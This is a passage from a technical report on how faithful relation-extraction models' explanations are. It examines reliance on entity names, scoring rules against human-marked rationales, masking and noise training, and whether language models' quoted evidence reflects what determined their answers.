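All five models that Chen and colleagues could score stayed below 10%. They left out EIDER because its way of combining documents with selected sentences doesn't suit gradient methods.

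A score below 10% is worse at a small K than at a large one, because the formula divides by K even when people marked fewer than K words. In the example, people marked three words and the formula divides by four, so even a perfect ranking can't reach 1. With 3.8 marked words per fact, the average ceiling is about 38% at K = 10 and 7.6% at K = 50, so a score below 10% is almost unavoidable at K = 50. These ceilings would be higher if the total of 27,732 counts a word only once when it supports several facts. At K = 1 the ceiling is 100%, and a score below 10% means that the top word was a marked one for fewer than one fact in ten. Dividing by the number of marked words when it is smaller than K would remove the problem.

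The formula also penalises a model for citing names in a good rationale. If the top six words are, in order, "SpaceX", "Elon", "Musk", "was", "founded" and "by", AP(6) is 0.19. If the same six words are reordered so that the three relation words come first, it is 0.50.

### Agreement with people and reliance on names

Chen and colleagues describe MAP as a measure of understanding that identifies trustworthy models. Their evidence is that models with a higher MAP also responded more to the masking and antonym edits. The order matches for masking but less closely for antonyms, where SSAN, which was near the bottom by MAP, changed slightly more answers than the higher-ranked DocuNet. Five models are also too few to establish a rule.

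MAP did not indicate which models relied on name shortcuts. ATLOP with BERT had the highest MAP, meaning its attributions matched human evidence slightly better than its rivals' did, yet it scored lowest in all three tests with changed names.

More recent work on other tasks also finds that the plausibility of a model's explanations does not reliably indicate what the model relies on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares training objectives for improving models' explanations. The objectives that constrain attribution scores did most to make explanations plausible. The largest reductions in shortcut reliance came mainly from training for sufficiency, and only where the shortcut was separable from the real evidence. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found no consistent relationship between agreement with human rationales and how well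 a small part of the network could reproduce the model's behaviour. RoBERTa models often did well on agreement but poorly on reproduction, and several BERT models did the reverse.

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a strong correlation between language models' accuracy and their agreement with human rationales. This is consistent with the other results, because a model can have high accuracy on an ordinary test set whether or not it uses a shortcut.

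#### When the attribution method is wrong

Low agreement can also come from the attribution method. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that faithful scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and that the model must have trained on the kind of changed input that defines the scores. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure the response to tiny changes, while people delete or replace whole words. Integrated gradients seems to fail the second as well, since it uses word vectors partway between a baseline and the real input, which never occur in ordinary training.

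In a study by Klöser and colleagues, a gradient method missed reliance on names. They trained RoBERTa on ACE 05, a collection of news and conversations, and searched for the smallest input that gave the same answer as the full sentence. One procedure started with the two entities and added words in a fixed order until the model gave the original answer with enough confidence. It often stopped before adding any words. Two people who did the same task usually needed some context.

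The other procedure, input reduction, started with the full sentence and used gradients to remove the least influential words. It hardly ever left only the names, though it should have in the same cases, and on average it left more words. A developer who used only input reduction would have concluded that the model needed the context.

To find out which procedure was right, Klöser and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the context to change the relation while keeping the two entities the same. The model changed its answer for 84% of the rewritten sentences when it had originally needed context, but for only 41% when the entities had been enough. Each figure comes from 120 sentences built on 12 entity pairs, and the results varied widely between pairs. Still, the difference supports the procedure that started from the names.

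Relying on the entities is less of a fault in ACE 05 than elsewhere, because every entity pair has a relation and an "entity" can be an ordinary noun such as "wife", which nearly states the relation. Even that clue can mislead, as in the paper's example "his wife and one of my friends are coworkers".

#### When people missed valid evidence

A word that people left unmarked can also be good evidence. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recover relations from a language model's internal states. For the relation "crosses", the influential words included "crosses" but also "Bridge", which is often part of a name and indicates the entity's type. Across relations, the influential words only weakly matched the words most typical of each relation. A comma can also be informative, as in "Dave Barger, chief executive", where it links the title to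 the person. A full stop is harder to justify as evidence, though a model may use it merely to store information about the sentence. Chen and colleagues accept that the special tokens at the edges of the input can have a harmless role of this kind.

People also disagree about which words to mark. Tang and Surdeanu's two annotators reached a kappa of 69.8%, where 0 is agreement by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. Some disagreements were mistakes, but others arose because a sentence had two valid rationales. If someone is "the CEO and president" of a company, either title shows that the person is a top employee. A model that cites "president" shouldn't be penalized when the annotator chose "CEO".

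### How scoring rules hide or reward a names-only rationale

Whether a comparison with human marks exposes a names-only rationale depends on how it treats the names. The table scores three rationales for the SpaceX sentence under four rules, as F1 out of 100, with "was founded by" as the marked relation words:

| Rule | SpaceX, Elon Musk | was founded by | SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
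| Names left out of the comparison | nothing to score | 100 | 100 |
| Names count as errors | 0 | 100 | 67 |
| Names and relation words count as correct | 67 | 67 | 100 |
| Only names count as correct | 100 | 0 | 67 |

The first rule, which Tang and Surdeanu applied to attribution methods, can completely hide a name shortcut. Suppose "SpaceX", "Elon" and "Musk" have attribution scores of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, while "founded", "by" and "was" have 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and all other words have lower scores. With the names removed, the top three words are "founded", "by" and "was", exactly the words people marked, even though their scores total 0.06, compared with 0.90 for the names.

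The second rule resembles Chen and colleagues' MAP. It exposes the names-only rationale but also lowers the score of the best rationale in the table. Under the third rule, a names-only rationale scores 67, the same as a rationale with all the relation words and no names. In a sentence with long names and a single relation word, the names-only rationale would score even higher.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the last rule to evaluate attribution methods in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*. They trained BERT to predict relations and counted an attribution as correct if it gave high scores to the words naming the subject and object and low scores to all other words. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen name word outranks a randomly chosen other word. Random ranking would score 0.5. On NYT, integrated gradients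 scored 0.948 and their own method scored 0.958.

These figures are better read as a measurement of the model than as a success in finding important words, which is how the paper presents them. They show that the model's most influential words on NYT were nearly always the names. This is consistent with a name shortcut, since NYT's labels come from a database. On WebNLG, whose sentences people wrote to express given facts, the two methods reached only 0.663 and 0.724. The context is more reliable there, but the texts also contain more names from other facts, which count as errors. In one of the paper's examples, the new method highlights "lived" along with the place names, and the rule counts that relation word as a mistake.

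A better practice would be to report recall on the relation words separately:

relation-word recall = marked relation words in the rationale / all marked relation words

This score is 0 for "SpaceX, Elon Musk" and 1 for the other two rationales in the table, however the names are treated. If a text supports the relation in several ways, the score should use the set of marked words that the rationale covers best, so that a rationale citing only "president" still gets full credit.

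Recall should be reported with the rationale's length, because a rationale that quotes the whole text has a recall of 1. Of the methods Tang and Surdeanu compared with human marks, the selector they adapted from Lei and colleagues had the highest recall, but it marked nearly every word. For attribution methods, reports should also give the share of the total score that falls on the names. In the example with scores of 0.90 and 0.06, recall on the top six words would be perfect, and only that share would show that the relation words had hardly mattered.

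## How hiding names during training changes explanations

Comparing the words a model cites as evidence with the words people marked can reveal a mismatch, but not its cause. One possible cause is that the model relies on names instead of context. Training the model without names can test this. If its explanations improve, the names were probably part of the problem. Most work on name shortcuts reports only how well models predict relations. That includes the work on MixDebias, He and colleagues' method of swapping names during training, and on CoRE, which corrects the predictions of trained models.

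### Ranking sentences with and without names

Shahbazi, Fern and colleagues (2020) also measured explanations in *Relation Extraction with Explanation*, using a version of the NYT collection. Their models receive a bag of all the sentences that mention a given pair of entities. A database supplies the relation for the bag as a whole, so the training data don't indicate which sentences support it. For example, the bag for Namibia and Windhoek has the label "capital". One of its sentences calls Windhoek Namibia's capital, but another, about a man who advertised his commitment to investing in Namibia on a billboard in Windhoek, doesn't support the label.

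The simpler of their two models turns each sentence n into a vector xₙ and gives it an attention weight αₙ. The weights in a bag add up to 1, and the score of a relation is

score = Σ αₙ (xₙ · r) + b

where r is a learned vector for the relation and b is a constant. The attention weights double as an explanation because they rank the sentences by importance. Shahbazi and colleagues also computed three other rankings. Leave-one-out measures how much the score falls when a sentence is removed, saliency is the size of the score's gradient with respect to the sentence vector, and the third ranking multiplies that gradient by the vector itself.

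To evaluate the rankings, they labelled whether each sentence in 1,950 test bags supports the bag's relation. This produced 1,097 pairs of one supporting and one irrelevant sentence from the same bag. Agreement with these labels is a rank correlation, Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.73 means that about 87% of the pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.24 means about 62% are. A random ranking would get about 50% of them right.

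The attention model received the entities as names, as fine-grained types or as both. AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve up to a recall of 40%, so a perfect model would score 40. The other columns give the correlation of each ranking with the human labels:

| Attention model trained on | AUC | Attention | Leave-one-out | Saliency | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 25.1 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
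| Types | 26.1 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Types and names | 27.4 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Names, with distractors | 27.1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Types, with distractors | 27.7 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the model also received the names. Adding the names raised the AUC from 26.1 to 27.4 but cut the attention correlation from 0.73 to 0.24. The other three rankings also got worse, as did all four rankings of the second model, which weights sentences with a classifier trained on additional labelled data.

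But in the first row, with names and no types, the attention correlation was already 0.69, so replacing names with types improved it only slightly. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that names keep the model from using the context. Perhaps many labels could be predicted from names and types together but not from names alone. Shahbazi and colleagues didn't test this.

The rows also aren't fully comparable, because each correlation covers only the bags for which that model gave the correct relation a probability of at least 0.76. A model with both names and types may be confident about more bags in which the entities alone reveal the relation, and the sentence weights matter least in those bags. For bags where the correct relation got a probability of at most 0.25, no model's attention correlation exceeded 0.21, so the rankings are least useful where the model misses the relation.

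### Why accuracy and explanations moved apart

The AUC measures agreement with the database's labels, which depend only on the pair of entities. Names raise the AUC because they help a model identify the pair, but they can't help it rank the sentences in a bag, which all contain the same two names. Once the names are enough to predict the label, giving more weight to the right sentence hardly lowers the training loss.

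A good attention ranking may not affect the answer. Suppose xₙ · r is 3 for every sentence in the SpaceX bag. The score is then 3 + b for any set of weights, because the weights add up to 1. The model could put nearly all its weight on the founding sentence and still output the same score without it.

Leave-one-out tests more directly which sentences determined the answer, and its correlations are much lower. For the model with types and names, the correlation was 0.01, so removing a supporting sentence was hardly more likely to lower the score than removing an irrelevant one. The correlation was still only 0.21 with types alone. With types, the attention ranking agrees well with the human labels, which makes it plausible, but it may not faithfully show what determined the answer.

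Shahbazi and colleagues also added separate vectors for the two entities, derived partly from Wikipedia facts, after the model had combined the sentences. These vectors raised the AUC of the attention model with types from 26.1 to 31.5, a much larger gain than any change to the sentences produced. A model with these vectors could rank the sentences perfectly and still take its answer from the entity vectors. The paper doesn't specify whether its correlations come from models with or without the entity vectors.

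### Distractor sentences

In their second change to training, Shahbazi and colleagues added a sentence that the model should learn to ignore. For each relation in a bag, they took a sentence from another bag whose entities have the same types but not that relation, and replaced its entities with those of the first bag. A sentence about a company suing its former accountant might become "SpaceX sued its former accountant, Elon Musk". If no suitable sentence existed, they used a random one from a bag without any relation.

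Let c be a sentence's contribution to the relation's score, measured by gradient × input. The added loss is

loss = max(0, margin + c_distractor − c_best) + |c_distractor|

where c_best is the highest contribution of any original sentence and the margin is tiny (0.00001). If the founding sentence contributes 0.6 and the distractor 0.5, the first term is zero and the loss is 0.5. If the distractor contributes 0.7, the loss rises to about 0.8. Because the distractor contains the same names or types as the original sentences, a model that relies only on those will give it a similar contribution and incur the penalty.

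With types and distractors, the attention model reached an AUC of 27.7 and an attention correlation of 0.70. That AUC is slightly higher than with types and names, so accuracy could improve without making the explanations worse. The distractors improved the saliency ranking but slightly lowered the attention correlation. For the second model with types, the distractors raised the attention correlation from 0.28 to 0.45 and the gradient × input correlation from 0.40 to 0.49. The latter increase is less surprising because the loss uses gradient × input.

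All these explanations rank sentences, not words. The names or types are the same in every sentence of a bag, so the model must use something else to rank the sentences well, but the ranking doesn't show which words it used. The model could recognise the right sentence by the word "capital" or by an accidental feature such as the sentence's length.

### The costs of masking

Entity masking replaces entity names with their types in both training and testing. Zhang and colleagues introduced it along with TACRED to tell the model the entity types and to prevent it from overfitting to particular entities. They didn't test how much masking contributed to their results.

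Three published example sentences show the attention weight of each word. Words such as "graduated from", "niece" and "chairman" received high weights, but the model also tended to put a lot of weight on the placeholder for the object. Masking may therefore turn a names-only rationale into one that contains only placeholders, which still leaves out the relation words.

Masking also removes useful information. Zhang, Qi and Manning (2018), in *Graph Convolution over Pruned Dependency Trees Improves Relation Extraction*, trained one model on SemEval with the names and another with the names masked. On ordinary development data, the model trained with names scored an F1 of 83.6 and the masked model scored 74.7. When an unknown-word symbol replaced the names, the model trained with names fell to 62.4, while the masked model stayed at 74.7.

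This shows that the first model depended on the names, but it exaggerates the problem of unfamiliar names. SemEval pairs ordinary nouns, and even an unfamiliar noun, unlike the symbol, usually has a meaning the model can use. In another of their experiments, a model that saw only the two nouns joined by "and" scored 65.1 with word vectors pretrained on general text and 47.9 without them, so the nouns' meaning accounts for much of their contribution. *Improving Relation Extraction with Knowledge-attention* (2019) describes the same dilemma on SemEval, where masking lowers the scores but keeping the names encourages memorisation.

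Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, compared masking with an input that contains both names and types. For example, "Bill was born in Seattle" becomes "@ * person * Bill @ was born in # ^ city ^ Seattle #" in their format for RoBERTa. They also made a test set from which they removed every item with an entity that appears in the training data. The F1 scores were:

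| Test set and input | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED, names masked | 69.6 | 70.6 | 60.9 |
| TACRED, names and types | 71.5 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Re-TACRED without familiar entities, names masked | 83.8 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| Re-TACRED without familiar entities, names and types | 87.0 | 89.8 | 91.7 |

The RoBERTa model with names and types is IRE, which the earlier tests with changed names also used. Masking lowers its score so much partly because RoBERTa handles new special symbols poorly. Even with the names kept, marking the types with such symbols instead of punctuation lowered the score by 3.6 points.

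Names helped even when they were absent from the training data, so labels remembered from training can't explain the gain. It more likely comes from the narrower entity types that names suggest and from facts the model learned in pretraining. This result supports keeping names for accuracy, but it doesn't show that models given names use the context.

Some of the measured benefit of entity information may also come from bad labels. Adding types to names raised F1 by 3.1 to 3.9 points on TACRED, but by only 0.5 to 1.5 points on the items whose labels stayed the same in Re-TACRED. Zhou and Chen suspect that some annotators chose a label from the two entities without reading the whole sentence. If so, a model that does the same would score better on the original labels.

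Less complete masking keeps more information. *Improving Relation Extraction by Pre-trained Language Representations* (2019) describes replacing a name with an unknown-word symbol, the entity's type, its role as subject or object, or both its type and role. *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (2019) masks names in a claim and its evidence because they had received large attention weights. It gives each entity a numbered tag and reuses the tag whenever the entity reappears. In relation extraction, such tags could show that two mentions refer to the same person, which ordinary type placeholders hide.

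Another option is to hide names only some of the time during pretraining. *Entity or Relation Embeddings* (2023) compared masking 15% of entity names with masking 15% of all words. Masking random words gave better results, so the comparison gave no sign that names in particular needed hiding.

None of these masking experiments measured how well explanations matched human evidence or the model's behaviour. Tang and Surdeanu did compare a masked model's explanations with human-marked evidence, but they had no unmasked model for comparison, so their results don't show what masking changed.

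Masking also makes explanations less useful for detecting name shortcuts. A masked model can't base its answer on "SpaceX" or "Elon Musk", and its explanation can't cite them. If the developer then deploys a version trained with names because it scores higher, the masked model's explanations don't show whether that version uses the shortcut.

Masking the subject and object also leaves all other names in the text. In Zhang, Qi and Manning's masked model, one of the three most influential word pairs for TACRED's shareholder relation linked the object's placeholder to the name "Buffett". They attribute this to how often his name appears near statements about shareholders. Under this report's definition, "Buffett" is a context word in such a sentence, so even a rationale made of context words can reflect a memorized association with a name.

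### Adding noise to names

Mensah and colleagues tried to keep some of the information in names while making models depend on it less. Their variational method changes the vector of each word in an entity name before the language model reads the sentence:

1. Two small networks compute a mean μ and a standard deviation σ from the word's vector x.
2. The method draws a noisy vector z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
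3. It replaces x with a mixture, (1 − β)x + βz. In the experiments β is 0.5, so half of the original vector remains.

Context words keep their vectors. The training objective is

loss = relation error + α × KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) )

where α balances the two terms. The second term penalises noisy vectors that reveal much about the name. For one coordinate it equals

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1, the coordinate is the same random noise for every name and the penalty is zero. If μ = 2 and σ² = 0.1, the coordinate identifies the name much more precisely, and the penalty is about 2.7.

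The F1 scores for LUKE show that noise preserves more accuracy than masking. The swapped test sets contain new names of the same broad types:

| Training | TACRED | TACRED, swapped | REFinD | REFinD, swapped | BioRED | BioRED, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 71.1 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Masked names | 63.6 | 61.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 40.2 |
| Noisy names | 70.4 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

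With RoBERTa, adding noise raised the score on swapped TACRED from 61.5 to 67.2. Another method, which replaces a name's vector with a point among the vectors of similar entities, scored about the same, at 67.5.

A model that receives only entity types should be almost unaffected when names are replaced with others of the same type. This was true on REFinD, but on BioRED the model's score fell by 13 points. The swapped BioRED test set therefore probably differs from the original in more than its names, which casts doubt on the BioRED comparison.

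Mensah and colleagues also present the variance σ² as an explanation. They interpret a low variance as reliance on the entities and a high variance as reliance on the context. But the variance can't reliably show how much the model used the names in a given prediction, because the networks compute σ from the name's own vector before the language model has processed the rest of the sentence. "SpaceX" and "Elon Musk" would get essentially the same variance in the founding sentence and the press-conference sentence, even if the model used the context in only one of them.

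Their results on REFinD also fit this interpretation poorly. When unfamiliar names replaced the original ones, the share of LUKE's test items with a variance below 0.1 rose from 4.6% to 13.2%. By their reading, the model relied more on entities when it knew less about them. If high variance meant reliance on context, new names should also reduce performance least on the items with the highest variance. But for the top 10% of items by variance, F1 was 71.9 with the original names and 54.6 with the new ones. The two groups contain different items, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the claim.

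A simpler possibility is that the variance reflects the kind of name the model received. The items with the highest variance mostly concern when an organization was formed, while low-variance items often pair a person with a job title. As further support for their reading, Mensah and colleagues masked individual words in four example sentences and found that "incorporated" mattered in the high-variance cases. Apart from that test, they measured only prediction accuracy.

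### Learning which words are shortcuts

Masking and noise treat every name as suspect. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, instead try to find out which words a particular model uses as shortcuts. They first train a select-then-predict model without human rationales. They then run it on the 25% of training examples for which they use human marks, and apply a simple rule:

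potential shortcut = selected by the model and not marked by people

In one film review, the model selected "received a lukewarm response on review sites". This phrase predicts a negative label, but annotators hadn't marked it because other people's opinions don't make a film bad. To exclude isolated words, the method counts only runs of at least three words or word pieces.

The next step trains the predictor to treat these passages as uninformative. When it receives only the shortcut, it should give every label the same probability:

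loss = KL( uniform distribution ‖ predictor's output for the shortcut )

A second version trains a network to produce vectors similar to those of known shortcuts, so that it can apply a similar penalty to texts that people have not marked. Yue and colleagues also created extra training examples by replacing the shortcut words with random or similar words.

They measured both predictions and rationales on five collections from *ERASER*. Compared with the same kind of model without shortcut discovery, the uniform loss improved agreement with human rationales on all five, by 0.8 to 5.9 points of token F1, and improved predictions on four. On the fact-checking collection, however, its token F1 was 46.6, compared with 63.9 for Paranjape and colleagues' bottleneck model with the same share of human marks. None of the five collections involves relation extraction.

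The method would need several changes to work on entity names. It requires human-marked rationales for relations, with names marked separately. The rule will never identify names as a shortcut if annotators include them in every rationale, but if annotators always leave them out, it will flag names even in the Camp Hope sentence, where "Iraq" is needed to choose the label. The minimum of three consecutive words would also miss "SpaceX" and "Elon Musk".

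The uniform target is wrong for names too. The predictor would have to give each of TACRED's 42 labels a probability of 1/42 when it sees only the names, even though some relations, such as "religion", are impossible between an organization and a person. A better target would be the distribution of labels for the two entity types, which would remove the influence of the particular names but keep that of the types.

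The earlier invented example shows how this could change a rationale. Adding "was founded by" to the names raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.97, and a length penalty λ₁ above 0.025 per word removed the phrase. Suppose training lowers the probability from the names alone to 0.50, the share for that pair of types, and leaves the probability with the phrase at 0.97. The phrase then reduces the error from 0.693 to 0.030, or about 0.22 per word, so the selector would keep it at penalties almost nine times as high. Nobody has tested whether a relation extraction model trained this way would select those words.

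## When a language model quotes its own evidence

A developer can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model for the relation and the words that support it. The reply may look like the output of a select-then-predict model, for example "founded by" with the quotation "was founded in 2002 by". But the language model writes the quotation as ordinary output, and its answer doesn't have to depend on it.

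If the prompt asks for the answer first, the probability of the whole reply is

p(answer | text) × p(quote | text, answer)

The first factor doesn't contain the quote, so the written quote can't have influenced the answer. If the prompt asks for the quote first, the probability is

p(quote | text) × p(answer | text, quote)

Now the answer can depend on the quote, but the model's input still includes the full text and both names. In a select-then-predict model, the second factor would be p(answer | quote) alone.

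The model may also have stored the fact during pretraining. It can then answer from memory and quote a phrase that fits. The quote is accurate and convincing but isn't the reason for the answer. According to He and colleagues, large language models make entity bias worse because they disregard text that contradicts their stored knowledge. When Efeoglu and Paschke swapped names, scores fell by only a few points on average, so the size of the problem is unclear. Some outside knowledge is also necessary. Arzt and colleagues give the example "Idaho businesswoman", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that Idaho is a place.

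### Whether the quote exists and supports the answer

A quote generated by a language model may not appear in the source text. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that SEMQA, an existing method for answering with quotations, often produced such quotes. The paper's own method allows the model only to copy from the source while it writes a quotation. In every test, at least 98.1% of the resulting quotes matched the source exactly. The paper calls this faithfulness, but a model can copy words exactly without having used them to reach its answer.

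Larger models now copy well without such restrictions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen language models 222 clinical questions and told them to support every claim with a verbatim quote from medical guidelines. A program checked the quotes against the source, and another language model judged whether they supported the claims. Some of the results, as percentages of all claims, were:

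| Model | Has a verbatim quote | Quote supports at least part of the claim | Quote supports the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always quoted something relevant but often quoted too little. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of its claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A names-only rationale is an extreme case of the same fault, since "SpaceX" and "Elon Musk" are verbatim quotes that leave out the words stating the relation. Relations are probably easier to support than clinical claims, which often contain several details. The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotes, so these figures show how well the quotes support the claims but not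 whether the model used the quoted words.

### Whether a bad quote signals a wrong answer

A quote that doesn't report the model's reasoning could still be useful if bad quotes tended to come with wrong answers. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) calls this external faithfulness, as opposed to internal faithfulness, which is faithfulness in the usual sense. Elbakian and Carton gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a few worked examples, then asked for a label and supporting quotes on five tasks, with 300 items each. None of the tasks was relation extraction. The table compares GPT-4's quotes with the evidence people had marked:

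| Task | F1 when the label is right | F1 when it is wrong | Precision when wrong | Recall when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference (treatment effects) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

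The design of the tasks may partly explain the two largest gaps. In WikiAttack, people marked evidence only in comments that contain an attack. A model that wrongly finds an attack in a harmless comment has to quote something, and any quote counts as an error. This would explain the very low precision and high recall, if the calculation gives full recall for comments with no marked evidence. SciFact has a similar label for documents without relevant evidence. In relation extraction, "no relation" would have the same effect, because a model that outputs a false relation must quote words nobody marked.

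Elbakian and Carton also asked whether wrong answers came with imprecise quotes, which add misleading words to the right evidence, or incomplete ones, which miss the evidence. GPT-4's quotes covered most of the marked evidence in 26 of its 41 errors on MultiRC, 38 of 50 on SciFact and 72 of 77 on WikiAttack, but missed it in 44 of 55 errors on HealthFC. Elbakian and Carton conclude that imprecise quotes account for more errors than incomplete ones. They consider this good news because a person can more easily correct a misreading when the evidence is shown. But if items without evidence automatically get full recall, the counts for SciFact and WikiAttack overstate how often the model found the right words.

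They then looked at the cases in which the quotes had missed the marked evidence. After they deleted that evidence from the document, GPT-4 still gave the right label in more than half of these cases on four of the five tasks. They interpret this as a sign that the document contained other usable evidence, but a model that had memorized or guessed the answer would produce the same result. In relation extraction, if a model still answers "founded by" after "was founded by" is deleted, another sentence may state the relation, or the names may have been enough. A names-only prompt would help to separate these two explanations.

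### How far a text moves the answer

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) introduces two scores for how much a model's answer about an entity depends on the text it reads. In the paper's example, a model reads "Harry hugged Voldemort" and is asked how friendly the two are. If the model has already learned about their rivalry, the sentence may have little effect on its answer, whereas the same sentence about Susie and Alia should largely determine the answer.

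The persuasion score compares the model's probabilities for all possible answers a with and without the context:

persuasion = Σ p(a | context, question) × ln [ p(a | context, question) / p(a | question) ]

The persuasion score is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and it is zero if the context doesn't change them. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts for the same question about the same entity.

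Suppose the question is who founded a company, and the only possible answers are the person in the table and "someone else". With invented probabilities, the scores are:

| Context | Answer | Probability without context | Probability with context | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | Elon Musk | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| SpaceX was founded by Nadia Brandt | Elon Musk | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
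| Harlow Freight was founded by Nadia Brandt | Nadia Brandt | 0.05 | 0.97 | 2.77 |

The first score is low, but this doesn't show that the model didn't use the sentence, because a careful reader who already knew the answer would hardly change their answer either. The second row is more informative because the text contradicts the stored fact, yet the model's answer barely changes.

Du and colleagues tested Pythia models, a family of older open language models, on 122 relations from a knowledge graph. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones on 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open and on 61 when they were yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and the answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

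One of their case studies, which is close to relation extraction, asked about the relationship between two famous people or characters. They found that context changed the answer less for well-known enemies than for well-known friends. So quotes about famous pairs are probably the weakest evidence of what the model relied on, and a developer who tests quotes only on such pairs will learn little.

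Du and colleagues computed the scores using only the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word), so the scores can't distinguish between two answers that begin with the same token. The susceptibility score also depends on the choice of contexts, and they sampled 600 per relation. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) addresses the amount of computation this score requires.

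A high persuasion score also doesn't show that the text moved the answer in the right direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much the context shifts the model's answers toward a chosen target. The score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For a quoted rationale, the target would be the relation the quoted words state.

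### What makes a model add a citation

A model can get its answer from a text while something else determines what it cites. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They gave it each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to add a citation.

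Replacing the activation at the second appearance of "Uganda", the one in the question, was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. The activation at the answer itself mattered less. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching entity names between document and question, and that the process that produces the citation may be largely separate from the one that finds the answer.

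The design favours this conclusion, however, because the irrelevant documents had the same structure and type of relation but different entities, so names were the main difference between the runs. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a better test. If the model cited that too, name matching would be a serious problem for quoted evidence, because every text in relation extraction contains the names of both entities.

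### CogRE and the reward for relation phrases

Training can make explanations mention relation words more often. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, describe the full system behind the phrase reward discussed earlier. The system is called CogRE and the reward Hit@Dict. The model sees an example sentence for a relation, without the relation's name, and decides in three steps whether a second sentence expresses the same one:

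1. It summarises how the two entities are related in each sentence, for example "Malcolm Peeler came from Pangburn".
2. It picks out the phrases in the summaries that convey the relation.
3. It writes an explanation that combines them, followed by "Yes" or "No".

With Qwen2.5-14B on one-shot NYT29, these steps alone gave an F1 of 24.65, and training with both rewards raised it to 48.11. Rewarding only correct answers hardly changed the model. For Phi-4, rewarding only correct answers raised F1 from 17.28 to 41.02, and adding Hit@Dict raised it by only four more points. So the gain for Qwen may be large partly because the model failed to start learning when trained without Hit@Dict.

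The score also doesn't show that the model uses the sentences. In tests by Chakma and colleagues, a smaller Qwen model reached 50.7 on a few-shot version of NYT29 from entity names alone. It had the advantage of a description of each relation, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

#### What counts as an entity-related phrase

The appendix lists the phrases that Hit@Dict counts for each relation, but doesn't mark the entity-related ones, which score 0.4 instead of 1.0. Many look like words for entity types, such as "city" and "location" for one place containing another. The list for ethnicity consists of "American", "Italian", "Manchu", "Russian" and "Tejano", which would usually be the object's name. The list for where an ethnic group lives includes "gas", "loan" and "pipelines", which presumably come from a few news stories.

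The reward can therefore reinforce repeating a name or relying on an accidental association. The weights seem to matter little, since changing a weight from 0.4 to 0.2 or 0.6 kept F1 between 47 and 49.

#### What the human raters measured

Two raters scored explanations on a scale of 0 to 3, with one point for a correct and concise summary of each sentence and one for a reasonable comparison that fits the labels. Each total below covers 40 explanations, so the maximum is 120:

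| Model and collection | Before training | Reward for correct answers | With Hit@Dict added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TACRED | 89 | 93 | 111 |
| Phi-4, NYT29 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TACRED | 85 | 87 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NYT29 | 59 | 58 | 91 |

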